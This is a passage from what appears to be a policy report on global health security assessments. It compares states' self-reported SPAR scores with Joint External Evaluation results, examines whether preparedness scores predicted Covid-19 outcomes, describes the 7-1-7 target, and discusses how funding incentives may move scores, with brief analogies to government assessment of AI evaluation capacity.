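Some weak states may still inflate their scores. Tsai and Turbat noticed that some unfree states with low development and few doctors and nurses kept giving themselves 100 on more than 80% of the items. Averages over income groups can hide a few such governments. But the studies so far do not support treating weakness itself as a sign of inflated reporting. The health evidence suggests that a poorer government's account of its own ability to test AI deserves no more suspicion than a rich government's, though this is an inference, because no comparable scores exist for AI evaluation.

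Governments' incentives also make the result less surprising. In *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, a study of preparedness indicators based partly on interviews with officials and experts, Kentikelenis and Seabrooke (2022) argue that governments use poor results to attract attention and good results to deflect blame. A poor state that hopes for donor money may prefer a low score. A rich state gains little from a low score but can use a high one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, President Trump boasted that the United States ranked first on a privately run preparedness index.

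The evidence from the pandemic is more mixed. Satria, Tsai and Turbat (2022), in *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*, followed the SPAR scores of 154 states from 2019 to 2020. About 80% of the lower-middle-income states raised their scores, against 41% of the high-income states. Satria, Tsai and Turbat suggest that rich states used the crisis to judge themselves more strictly, while poorer ones had put new money into their health services, perhaps from aid.

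The aid explanation does not fit Satria and her co-authors' own results very well. They note that states hit harder by Covid-19 received more aid, but in their analysis the states where a larger share of patients died raised their scores by less. Some poorer states may have raised their scores without building much capacity. Nobody can tell from SPAR data alone, and the study had no external scores for comparison.

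### What causes the gap

The 2018 change in the self-reporting format probably explains more of the early gap than anything else. The old questionnaire had 256 mostly yes-or-no questions, and WHO converted the answers into percentages. SPAR and the JEE instead use levels that a state must complete in order.

The two methods can give very different scores for the same facts. Suppose a capacity has ten requirements, two for each level, and a state meets all but one at level 2 and one at level 5. A simple count of yes answers gives it 80%. A scale of levels gives it 20%, because the missing requirement at level 2 keeps it at level 1. This 60-point gap would appear even if the official answered honestly. Real cases were usually less extreme, but the gap runs in the same direction, because a count gives credit for advanced features that do not raise the level until the basic ones are in place.

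The timing supports this explanation, because the average self-given score fell by 22 points in the first year of the new form, and so many governments are unlikely to have become honest at the same moment. By inference from the health case, the same problem could arise if governments began scoring their own AI evaluation capacity. Honest institutes could score high on a checklist of staff, computers and contracts while still lacking something they need to run a test.

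The form cannot explain all of the gap, because self-given scores also fell between 2016 and 2017, when the questionnaire stayed the same. Tsai and Turbat found a significant drop on every capacity, for instance from 84 to 76 for coordination. More states reported in 2017 than in 2016, which affects the averages, but Tsai and Turbat also conclude that most countries lowered their own scores. JEEs had started in the meantime, and they mention that governments may have learned from the missions what the standards meant, or may have worried that visitors would expose them. They add that some states may have lost funding and actually become weaker.

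If governments lowered their scores because they had learned the standard, the scores should stay lower in the years after a mission, but if they feared exposure, the scores should rise again. The 2026 study cannot distinguish these explanations because it includes only years in which a state held a JEE, when officials either expected visitors or had just received them. The gap in ordinary years could be wider. Researchers could check this by following each state's SPAR scores in the years around its mission.

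In some poorer countries the yearly self-assessment has become more like a JEE. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how officials from four sectors in Sierra Leone meet for two or three days every year to complete the SPAR report, with support from WHO, CDC and other partners. They discuss the evidence for each score and also score the country with the JEE tool. A wide gap is less likely when foreign partners are involved in both assessments. This may partly explain why gaps in low-income states are modest, although nobody has counted how many of them work like this.

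Some differences arise because people read an indicator differently, even when nobody wants to mislead. *PHC Progression Model* describes pilots in five countries where insiders and outsiders scored the same primary health care services with the same tool. On average, the internal, external and final agreed scores were identical for 60% of the measures. For 7%, the internal score was two or more levels away from the final one. Some disagreement of this kind is normal and is not evidence about motives. But random disagreement would push states' own scores up as often as down, so it cannot explain why they are usually higher than the external ones.

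A more systematic reason is that officials may count a capacity because it exists, while external teams want to see it work. Bishowkarma and colleagues think external teams often apply international standards of evidence, whereas a state's own assessors may be satisfied that the capacity is there. The widest gaps they found, of more than 20 points over the whole period, were in early warning surveillance, emergency response and infection control. A ministry can describe these services on paper, but they depend on people acting correctly when they are needed.

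The evidence from Tsai and Turbat is also consistent with this. Human resources was the only capacity with no significant gap in either 2016 or 2017. They suggest that nearly every country had health professionals and a training programme, whatever their number or quality, and that the scoring rewarded this. When external assessors also score only whether something exists, they have little reason to disagree with a state's own score. The 2026 study's result for airports and ports fits less well, because responding to an emergency there is also a matter of practice, but the study found no clear gap.

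The contrast between existence and function only partly describes the JEE. *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* (Elhakim, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) describes both SPAR and the JEE as tools for finding out whether a capacity exists. WHO relies on simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies to find out whether the capacity works. A JEE team may ask for minutes, budgets and examples, but it seldom sees a system under pressure. The JEE therefore usually tests existence more strictly than SPAR does, rather than testing function.

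Deliberate overstatement is the hardest explanation to test because it leaves the same evidence as a generous reading. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke point out that WHO has no legal mandate to verify the scores states submit, so a government that overstates takes little risk unless it also invites a mission. The unfree states that kept giving themselves near-perfect scores are the most likely cases, although Tsai and Turbat could not show intent. Razavi and colleagues mention a milder possibility, social desirability bias, the tendency to choose answers that make one look good. This may be why the official in the invented country chose level 4.

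Volunteering also affects which gaps researchers can measure, because a government that knows its own scores are false has good reason not to invite anyone to check them. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* (Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) covers the first 55 states with published results, 69% of them low- or lower-middle-income. Within each region, these states mostly resembled the others in income, life expectancy, health spending and similar measures. This is somewhat reassuring, but a state's income does not show whether it reports honestly. By 2026 most WHO members had hosted a JEE, so the problem has shrunk, except in the Americas, where the 2026 study found only two usable cases.

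Finally, Bishowkarma and her co-authors write that no gold standard exists and that JEE results depend on who is on the external team and what they know. Differences between teams add noise to every gap, but they would produce a general trend only if teams had become more lenient or stricter over the years. Kandel and colleagues report that average JEE scores fell slightly between 2017 and 2018, so growing leniency does not explain why the gap closed that year. The published averages for later years are not detailed enough to rule out growing leniency.

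The old form most likely caused most of the gap in 2016 and 2017, and generous readings probably explain much of the rest. Some states surely inflate their scores deliberately, but the studies have not measured how common this is, and they give no reason to think that it is mainly poor states that do it.

### Closer scores are not necessarily truer scores

A narrower gap is an improvement only if the self-reported scores have become more accurate. They could have moved closer to the JEE scores without becoming more accurate, since the two tools now share much of their wording and may draw on the same officials.

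In the invented country, the gap disappears if the visitors spend their week in the capital and accept level 4. It also disappears if the officials, who have met a JEE team before, choose level 3 on the next SPAR form because they know what visitors will ask for. The state's score would be closer to the truth only in the second case, but a researcher who saw only the two scores could not tell which case had occurred.

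A gap can widen even when a country reports honestly. If the country sends its procedures to all ten provinces in March and trains them by June, it may rightly claim level 4 in its SPAR report at the end of the year, although a JEE in February gave it level 3. The 2026 study counts both scores because they fall in the same calendar year, so it would record the difference as 20 points of overstatement.

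## Do the scores predict how a state copes with a real outbreak?

Countries with higher preparedness scores generally lose fewer people to infectious diseases in ordinary years. Early studies of Covid-19 found either no relationship between the scores and how countries fared, or more reported deaths in countries with higher scores. Some later studies that corrected for uncounted deaths and the age of the population found that countries with higher scores did better. Richer countries usually have higher scores, so it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from preparedness and how much from wealth.

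### Ordinary years

In *Are countries’ self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?*, Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul (2020) directly tested the scores that states gave themselves on the old questionnaire against 907 outbreak reports from 2016. The reports came from WHO's outbreak notices and ProMED-mail, a non-governmental service that gathers early warnings from the press and local observers. Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul sorted them by how badly each outbreak had gone. An outbreak among animals only, or one in people that only ProMED-mail had reported, counted as a good outcome. Spread to other regions of the country was worse, and a notice on WHO's website was worst, because it suggested that the outbreak had become an international concern.

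After adjustment for development, health resources and travel, outbreaks in countries with low 2016 scores had 7.83 times the odds of a worse outcome as outbreaks in countries with high scores. With the 2017 scores, the odds ratio was 2.23.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment. In the raw counts for the 2017 scores, low-scoring countries did better, with good outcomes in 61% of outbreaks compared with 51% in high-scoring countries. The outcome measure is also questionable, because when a government promptly notifies WHO, as the International Health Regulations (IHR) require, the resulting notice puts the outbreak in the worst group. And the 907 reports came from fewer than a hundred countries, so they provide much less independent evidence than 907 unrelated reports would. Satria and colleagues cite a second study, of disease threats between 2010 and 2016, in which a 10% higher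 self-reported score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border events.

Gupta and colleagues compared the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) scores of 55 countries with the years of healthy life lost there to communicable diseases. Countries with higher scores tended to lose fewer years, with a correlation of −0.83. But the scores were almost as strongly correlated with income per person, at 0.81. Among the 23 African countries in the sample, the correlation with disease was only −0.17, which is not statistically different from zero, although the scores were still correlated with deaths among young children. So the JEE clearly separates rich countries from poor ones, but there is less evidence that it separates better-prepared poor countries from worse-prepared ones.

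Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, adjusted for income, age, access to health care, democracy and tourism in 91 countries. Each additional percentage point on the JEE was still associated with about 3% fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019. At that rate, a country scoring 10 points higher than a similar one would have about a quarter fewer deaths. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, found the same pattern for deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 96 countries.

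Both results are encouraging for the JEE, but neither directly tests emergency response. Most deaths from communicable diseases are caused by infections that clinics treat every day, such as tuberculosis and pneumonia. A country with good clinics will have fewer of these deaths and will probably also score well on the JEE.

### The first studies of Covid-19

Many of the Covid-19 studies also used a third score, the Global Health Security Index. *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19* describes it as a joint project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, so governments do not score themselves or host a mission. Because the researchers work from documents, they can cover countries that would never invite a JEE, but they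 cannot visit laboratories. The average score in the first edition, published in October 2019, was 40.2 out of 100. The United States ranked first on this index.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither score correlated with how quickly countries detected Covid-19 or how many people died of it. Jain and colleagues found that three months into the pandemic, each additional JEE point was associated with about 5% more reported Covid-19 deaths. After six and twelve months, the estimates were 2% and 3%, and neither was statistically different from zero.

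Self-reported scores were no better at predicting outcomes. Wijesekara, Herath and colleagues, in *What States Say They Can Do and COVID-19 Status at Six Months*, found that countries with higher average scores in State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting (SPAR) had more reported cases and deaths per person. The correlation disappeared within most WHO regions, which suggests that it came largely from regional differences, such as population age or the number of tests, rather than from any harm caused by preparedness.

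*Learning from COVID-19* (Santalucia, Sorrentino and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of SPAR and the pandemic and reached a more favourable conclusion. Higher scores generally went with fewer cases and deaths, but the effect faded over time and some high-scoring countries still had many deaths. The nine studies are not equivalent tests, because one covers only Lebanon and another does not measure any outcome.

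In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, the most thorough of the early analyses, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates of all infections and deaths, including those that countries had missed, instead of official counts. They first calculated what each country's infection rate would have been with average values for conditions such as season, altitude, population density and income. They did the same for the share of infected people who died, adjusting for age, obesity, smoking and other risks. Then they compared the adjusted results with 28 measures, one at a time.

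Neither the JEE nor the Global Health Security Index had a meaningful relationship with infections or with the share of infected people who died, and neither did their components. Higher trust, both in other people and in government, was associated with fewer infections. If that relationship were causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. The trust figures come from surveys that do not cover every country, and high-trust countries may differ from others in many ways, so these percentages suggest that trust matters but are not a forecast.

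Two choices in the method made it harder to detect an effect of the preparedness scores. Because Bollyky and colleagues made 28 comparisons, they accepted a result only if its p-value was below 0.0018 instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces the risk of chance findings but also makes modest relationships harder to detect. They also removed the effect of income before testing the scores. Rich countries may do better partly because they can afford laboratories and epidemiologists, and the adjustment removes that benefit too.

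### Uncounted deaths, age and wealth

A country that tests more people finds more cases. In April 2020 the United States had carried out nearly 4 million tests and Nigeria nearly 7,000, according to Jain and colleagues, although Nigeria has almost two-thirds as many people. A country that scores high on laboratories and surveillance can therefore report more deaths than a lower-scoring country without having had more.

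Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues measured this distortion in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) by dividing reported deaths by estimated deaths. By the end of 2021, rich countries had counted about 75% of their Covid-19 deaths and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If a country in each group had lost 1,000 people per million, the rich one would have reported about 750 and the African one about 90, making the rich country's death rate look about eight times as high.

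Age distorts the comparison in the same direction. Bollyky and colleagues found that age explained 47% of the differences between countries in the share of infected people who died. Rich countries tend to have both older populations and higher scores, so their death rates would look worse even if they had responded as well as poorer countries.

After correcting for both problems and for income, Ledesma and colleagues found that a country with a 10% higher score on the Global Health Security Index, for example 55 instead of 50, had 13.5% fewer infections and 15.7% fewer deaths in the first 100 days. After 300 days the differences were 9.1% for infections and 10.3% for deaths, and the difference in deaths was at the edge of statistical significance. One of the authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

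Undercounting cannot fully explain why Bollyky and colleagues found no relationship, because they used estimates from the same research institute, which already corrected for it. The two teams differed in the period they covered, how many other conditions they adjusted for and how strict a threshold they applied. A relationship that appears under one reasonable method but not another is probably weak, even if it is real.

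The date of the comparison also matters. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. A country that the virus reached early could therefore appear to have coped badly in June 2020 but well a year later. These countries are fairly similar in wealth and population age, so the later result is some of the better evidence for the index, though it covers only a small group.

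Wealth remains the main rival explanation. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared index scores with excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be expected from earlier years. This measure does not depend on testing. Across 59 countries, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index mostly reflects a country's general level of development.

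That conclusion goes a little further than the data. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, so a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The scores also come from the 2021 edition, which is more recent than the 2020 deaths. Still, the results match what Gupta and colleagues found within Africa before the pandemic. In both studies, the scores worked well across very different countries and much less well among similar ones.

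Another response has been to compare the scores with outcomes beyond disease control. Satria and Tsai (2025), in *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19*, gave 80 countries a resilience score for 2021 that combined the state of the epidemic, the return to normal life and the quality of life. Countries with higher SPAR scores tended to have higher resilience scores, but only because of the quality-of-life component, which measured happiness, peacefulness, economic growth and human development. Those countries would probably have done well on most of these measures without a pandemic, so the result is weak evidence of how well their governments handled one.

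### Does a useful score have to predict anything?

In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the scores' failure to predict COVID-19 outcomes called for a "fundamental reassessment" of how the world measures preparedness. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that this failure is not a reason to reject the scores. Besides the problems with the data, they object that a single death total cannot represent a country's success over several years in which governments also had to protect schools and jobs and respond to new variants.

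Stoto and colleagues mainly argue that the scores should be judged by their purpose. WHO created SPAR to hold states to their obligations and the JEE to find gaps that governments and donors could fill. A good response requires laboratories, but it also requires leaders who use them well and a public that believes those leaders. The scores leave out leadership and trust, which Stoto and colleagues think is partly unavoidable because states cannot hold one another accountable for having good leaders. On this view, the JEE did its job if it found that a country had no way to transport samples, however that country fared in 2020.

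This is a good defence of the scores as a list of things to fix, but a weaker defence of the average score as a measure of how safe a country is, which is how politicians and journalists often use it. If the capacities are necessary, countries without them should also do badly. Maruta and Moyo (2022), in *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, report that 42 African countries averaged 40% on the JEE and 32% on the Global Health Security Index before the pandemic. Many of these countries reported few deaths, which would count against the claim if the reports were complete. But their populations are young and the region counted only about one in eleven of its deaths, so Covid-19 does not settle the question.

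Stoto and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Ledesma and others in which higher index scores were associated with lower excess mortality. The "risk environment" part of the index, which covers government effectiveness and public confidence, had the strongest relationship with mortality. The more traditional measures of preparedness, which are closest to what SPAR and the JEE cover, had a weaker one.

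### Declared and demonstrated capacity

Some of the weakness may come from the kind of evidence behind the scores. A state's declared capacity is what it reports having, such as a plan, a committee or a trained team. Its demonstrated capacity is what it has done in a realistic exercise or a real emergency. The invented country with ten provinces declared a working system for coordination between ministries. It would demonstrate that system if a provincial vet reported sick poultry on a Friday evening and the health ministry knew by Saturday.

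For *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026), the Independent Panel interviewed more than fifteen unnamed officials, academics and practitioners. An expert in field operations described current monitoring as focused on "plans and frameworks as opposed to operational functionality". An academic said that most of it measures "declared capacity" and called for stress tests. The panel itself considers how to assess readiness one of the most important unsolved problems in the field.

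The panel campaigns for stronger monitoring and offers no new measurements, but its complaint fits other evidence. Jain and colleagues say one possible reason the JEE did not predict Covid-19 deaths is that it focuses on whether policies and systems exist instead of how good they are. Earlier editions of the JEE called level 4 "demonstrated capacity", but the visiting teams relied mostly on documents and officials' accounts. By analogy, a government that listed its AI testers and computers would only be declaring its capacity, and would have to complete a test to demonstrate it.

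### Exercises, reviews and the 7-1-7 target

WHO's monitoring framework includes two voluntary tools that come closer to demonstrating a state's capacity. In a simulation exercise, officials respond to an invented emergency, either by talking through their response around a table or by sending out teams and samples. In an after-action review, the people who handled a real emergency go through what happened and why. Some countries also hold such reviews during an emergency.

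A simulation can show within a day that officials lack the right phone numbers, but the government usually knows when it will take place and can choose an easy scenario. The panel considers such exercises too rare, too uneven in quality and too inconsistent between countries for reliable monitoring. A review examines real events, but only after people have fallen ill. Neither method easily produces a score that can be compared with the previous year's.

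The 7-1-7 target measures how quickly a country responds to a real outbreak. The target is to detect the outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detection and complete seven early response actions within 7 days of notification. These actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely and informing the public. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines each date. For a disease that is new to an area, for example, the date of emergence is the day the first known patient develops symptoms.

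Suppose the patient falls ill on 1 March. A clinic records an unusual illness on 6 March and tells the district health office on 7 March, and the last of the seven actions is complete on 17 March. Detection took 5 days and notification took 1, so both were on time. The response took 10 days, so the country missed the full target. Officials then look for the cause of the delay and may find that the patient's sample waited four days for a vehicle.

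Bochner and colleagues tried this with governments in five countries. Two later studies, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, on Liberia, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, on Thailand, cover many more events.

| Countries and period | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Responded in 7 days | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
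| Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, 2018–2022 | 22 of 41 | 29 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 11 of 41 |
| Liberia, January 2024 to June 2025 | 97 of 134 | 131 of 134 | 79 of 134 | 58 of 134 |
| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,109 of 1,299 | 903 of 1,241 | 718 of 860 | 410 of 827 |

The shares of events that met all three targets were 27%, 43% and 50%. The Thai figure, 50%, excludes 608 of the 1,435 recorded events because dates were missing. If none of those had met all three targets, the share would be 29%.

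The causes of delay are often more useful than the percentages. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Most detection problems arose in clinics and communities, where a JEE team spends little of its week. Slow access to money was the most common obstacle to a response. Nigeria set up a fund for early investigations, and its median response time fell from 6 days to 2.

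Bochner and colleagues also checked whether the JEE covered the factors that had helped or delayed the responses. Of 291 such factors, 40 matched no JEE indicator, among them conflict, poor mobile coverage and lack of public trust. Another 40 matched an indicator, but its scoring levels did not cover them. So more than a quarter could not have affected a country's score. Of the 208 that could, 81% required level 4 or 5, which is some evidence that the upper levels of the JEE describe what a fast response needs.

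The 7-1-7 target also has weaknesses. In the five-country study, governments chose which events to include and assessed themselves, as they do in SPAR, although a date is harder to interpret generously than a word such as "disseminated". The target covers only the first days of an outbreak, so a country could meet it and still run out of hospital beds months later. Outbreaks that nobody notices are not recorded, which could make a country with poor surveillance look better than it is. In 2023, Bochner and colleagues, some of whom had helped propose the target, still left it to future work to test whether meeting it is associated with less illness and fewer deaths.

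## What does a state gain and pay when it is assessed?

A state that hosts a Joint External Evaluation (JEE) learns where its capacities are weak and gets the material for a costed plan. The main burden is the time its officials spend on the evaluation. Funding to fix the weaknesses often does not follow, which matters most to poorer states because they host most of the evaluations. The prospect of funding also gives a state reasons to score itself too low at some times and too high at others.

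### Who receives visitors

Almost every state scores itself each year, but few host an external team. WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness*, which reviews its work in 2025, counts 195 self-reports and 20 JEEs. Ramakrishnan's figure of 191 may refer to a different reporting round, since some states complete one year's report early in the next. The Independent Panel's *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025) counts 19 JEEs, 33 simulation exercises and 13 after-action reviews in 2024. WHO advises states to host a JEE every four to five years, which would require about 40 to 50 a year. At the present rate, assessing every state once would take about ten years.

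The visits are also unevenly spread across regions. All 47 countries in WHO's African region had hosted a JEE by April 2022, while the share in other regions ranged from 6% to 81% at the end of 2022. Sodjinou, Ayelo and colleagues (2022), in *Main challenges of the detection in the context of global health security*, put the Eastern Mediterranean and South-East Asia next after Africa. In the largest comparison of the two kinds of scores, by Bishowkarma and colleagues, 56 of the 108 cases came from Africa and two from the Americas.

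More recent missions follow the same pattern. WHO's online list shows 20 missions between October 2022 and November 2024 to countries alphabetically from Maldives to Tonga. Eight went to the African region and none to Europe or the Americas, and Qatar was the only high-income host.

Africa reached full coverage because WHO actively sought it. *Implementing Joint External Evaluations of the International Health Regulations (2005) capacities*, an account by people who ran the African missions, describes yearly targets and a consultant whose main job was to arrange the visits. Most countries volunteered, but several agreed only after WHO sent teams to persuade senior policymakers. WHO also invited officials from hesitant countries to watch a JEE elsewhere, and those countries later hosted their own. WHO and its partners paid for the missions, mostly with money from WHO, the European Union and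 CDC.

Rich states have had less reason to volunteer for a JEE because they don't need one to attract donors, and a low score could embarrass a government that presents itself as a leader in health. Some have taken part anyway, including the United Kingdom and Portugal in the 2015 pilots.

### Visitors and hosts

JEEs only partly fit the usual model of peer review, in which people in similar positions take turns judging one another. The 48 African missions (Zanzibar had its own) drew on 360 experts from 88 organisations, including WHO, CDC, the African Union's health agency, UN bodies, universities and governments. Many served more than once, and a typical team had 12 members.

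Twenty-two people led the missions, and one of them, who also co-wrote the African account, led 15. That probably made the scores more consistent, but almost a third of them depended on how one person interpreted the tool.

The arrangement came closest to peer review when WHO recruited national experts during a mission and sent them to evaluate neighbouring countries. Someone who has just defended a score at home knows which documents a ministry can produce and which it will struggle to find. But WHO had trouble finding experts on chemical events, radiation emergencies, border crossings and laboratory safety, and the first group it trained spoke only English. Late translations delayed missions in countries that use French, Portuguese or Spanish.

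The one-sided pattern has drawbacks. An official whose own country has never hosted a JEE can recommend a lower score for another country. Poorer states may then see the process as inspection by the rich, however WHO describes it. A field expert interviewed for the Independent Panel's 2026 report warned that monitoring will not work if countries see it as "punitive and self-interested". Rich states also miss out on outside scrutiny. Covid-19 exposed weaknesses in some high-scoring countries, and a foreign team might have asked awkward questions earlier.

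Some experts came from organisations that fund health projects. During the missions they identified areas their own institutions could support, so funding was ready for some gaps as soon as the team found them. The African account lists this as good practice. But an expert whose employer prefers to fund laboratories may look harder for problems there, and a host who wants the project has little reason to disagree. WHO's rules exclude local donors that already support the capacities under review, but not donors that might start supporting them later.

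### From a finding to a budget

After a JEE, the government should turn the recommendations into a National Action Plan for Health Security. In Africa, most of these plans cover five years and include rough cost estimates. Officials then write one- or two-year operational plans and look for funding at home or abroad.

In the invented country with ten provinces, the evaluators recommended a joint exercise in every province. Suppose each exercise costs $20,000. The planners list $200,000 for the exercises and $6 million for laboratories. The finance ministry pays for two exercises in the first year, and a donor that specialises in laboratories buys a sequencing machine. Nobody pays for the other eight exercises. Five years later a new team finds better laboratories and the same poor coordination, although the exercises would have cost a small fraction of what the donor spent.

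WHO's method for noticing this early is called resource mapping. A government compares the money it already has, from its own budget and from donors, with the items in its plan. This can reveal that two donors are paying for the same training or that nobody is funding an item. Seven countries did resource mapping in 2025.

African governments have been much better at writing plans than at paying for them. Forty-six of the 47 wrote one after their JEE, but the African account describes finding the money as a major challenge. For 2024, the Independent Panel counted only nine countries worldwide with a plan known to be within its implementation period. The two counts are compatible because most African countries had held their JEE by the end of 2018, so many five-year plans would have expired by 2024, and the panel could count only plans whose dates it knew. In 2025, WHO helped 22 countries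 write or update a plan.

Governments publish their JEE reports but often not the plans, so it is difficult for outsiders to work out what the plans would cost in total or what share has been funded. The only widely used total is an estimated global shortfall of $15 billion a year in preparedness spending, which does not show what any single state needs.

The Independent Panel says that remarkably little is known about who spends what on preparedness and what effect the spending has. In 2025, a G20 expert panel recommended an annual spending tracker, and WHO, the World Bank and the OECD are working on one.

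A field expert interviewed by the panel said that a route from assessment results to budgets, staffing or purchasing is "very, very rarely in place". Another interviewee, who holds a senior position in pandemic finance, called the JEE "super useful" but doubted that much would follow without political will and incentives. These are the opinions of a few unnamed people, but they agree with an earlier judgement by the independent committee that oversees WHO's emergency work, which found that the effect of JEEs and national action plans on core capacities was unclear.

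### The Pandemic Fund and its metric

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, is the main attempt to link assessments to funding. Its grants support preparedness, chiefly in low- and middle-income countries. Governments propose projects and carry them out with approved agencies, called implementing entities, which include WHO.

A government can use the gaps in its JEE report to justify a grant proposal. WHO's benchmarks list the actions a state needs to take to move up a level on each capacity, and more than 40 countries have used them to plan and cost their work or prepare proposals. The fund also uses the benchmarks to monitor the projects it supports.

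The fund also now has a formula for comparing countries, the Risk-Need Metric, which WHO built at the request of the fund's board. It combines data on the hazards a country faces, the vulnerability of its people, its capacity to respond, and the wider conditions that help or hinder a response. If people in two countries live equally close to animals that carry dangerous viruses, but one country has good laboratories and trained field teams and the other has neither, the second has the greater need, and the metric should steer money towards it.

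The Independent Panel calls the metric a step in the right direction, and WHO describes it as transparent and objective. But it compares countries, while a JEE compares the capacities within one country, so a grant could go to the right country and still pay for the sequencing machine instead of the exercises. In 2025 the panel asked the fund to pay more systematically for the priorities identified in reviews.

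WHO collects the states' own scores, organises the JEEs, and carries out projects that the fund pays for. It also built the metric, with help from other implementing entities, and few other bodies had the data and expertise to do so. But this means that agencies that help run the projects also helped design the metric that guides where the money goes, which is a good reason for outsiders to check its formula.

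### How money could move a score

A state benefits from looking weak before a grant decision. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke made this point about governments that hope for donor money. Allocating grants by formula may strengthen the incentive, because a lower capacity score then raises measured need by itself, without the convincing story a government needed when it had to persuade a donor. The size of the effect depends on how much weight the formula gives to capacity and on whether the data come from the state's own reports.

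After the grant, the incentive reverses. The ministry wants to show that it used the money well, the implementing entity wants a successful project, and the fund needs results to show its own donors.

The official in the invented country could serve both aims without lying. WHO's wording allowed her to choose level 3 or level 4 for coordination, depending on how she counted two provincial meetings. She could choose level 3 in the year of the application and level 4 when the project ends. The state would then report a gain of 20 points even if nothing had changed in the provinces.

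Donor money can also raise a score even when officials answer honestly. IHP's *Equity with Accountability* (2026), a commentary in the newsletter *International Health Policies*, gives the example of a donor-funded sequencing laboratory, which may count towards national capacity although its chemicals, software and maintenance depend on foreign funds. The JEE scale partly guards against this by requiring secure funding for some years at level 4. A team that asks who will pay for the chemicals in three years' time should therefore stop at level 3, but an official who fills in the yearly form alone may not ask.

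The score comparisons are only indirect evidence of whether any of this happens. Low-income states have reported scores close to their JEE results, which is evidence against widespread inflation but does not rule out understatement. A JEE is better at catching inflation than understatement, because visiting assessors ask for documents that support a high score but rarely have reason to ask officials to prove a weakness. Officials who want a low score also help to settle the JEE score. Many poorer states' self-reported scores rose in the first year of Covid-19, when aid was flowing, but that rise is just as ambiguous.

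A sharper test would compare the yearly scores of successful and unsuccessful applicants to the Pandemic Fund before they applied, after they applied and when the funded projects ended. If scores dipped before applications and recovered soon afterwards, before the projects had built anything, that would be hard to explain unless states had lowered their scores to win grants. Judging from health, the same problem would arise if governments used a score for AI evaluation capacity to allocate computing power or money for testing.

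### Does the work repay the effort?

The burden of an assessment falls mostly on people who already have other jobs, like the 45 national experts who prepared Cameroon's JEE. During the African missions, hosts often held the workshops in the city where the officials worked, and the officials' offices called them back in the middle of sessions. For some technical areas, nobody in the room knew the subject, which slowed the evaluation or left the team unable to judge the real capacity. Because staff turnover was high, some of what officials learned was lost when they left.

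The JEE is only one of many exercises. In 2025 WHO also supported risk assessments, workshops that bring together human and animal health services, resource mapping, simulation exercises and three kinds of review during or after emergencies, besides the yearly report. A ministry with four epidemiologists may have to send the same person to all of them.

The Independent Panel concludes that monitoring takes a great deal of time and institutional capacity from lower-income countries, gives them little practical benefit and sometimes seems extractive to them. One interviewee said countries see it as extra work that does not help them make choices. The African account also warns that low- and middle-income countries may refuse further assessments unless they expect funding to act on the results.

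So far, states have not refused assessment in large numbers. All eight African missions in the part of WHO's list described above were repeat visits, because every country in the region had already hosted one. That doesn't prove the hosts found the first round worthwhile, since WHO encourages repeat visits and a recent JEE may help a government applying for a grant.

Defenders of the process reply that the work itself has value, whatever happens to the funding. Many national experts first learned about the International Health Regulations (IHR), or first saw how their own jobs related to them, in the workshop before their country's self-evaluation. In some countries the animal and human health services had hardly worked together before the JEE brought them together. Sierra Leone's yearly scoring meeting does something similar without a foreign mission.

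This reply comes mainly from people who ran the missions, and they offer no measurements of what officials learned or how long new contacts lasted. It is still credible, because the 7-1-7 studies found that outbreaks often go badly over practical problems, such as a clinic not suspecting a disease or money arriving late. People who know one another can sometimes fix such problems quickly. The benefit probably depends on how the government does the work. One officer can compile a report by e-mail with little effort, but almost nobody learns from it. Many people learn from a careful self-evaluation, which takes months.

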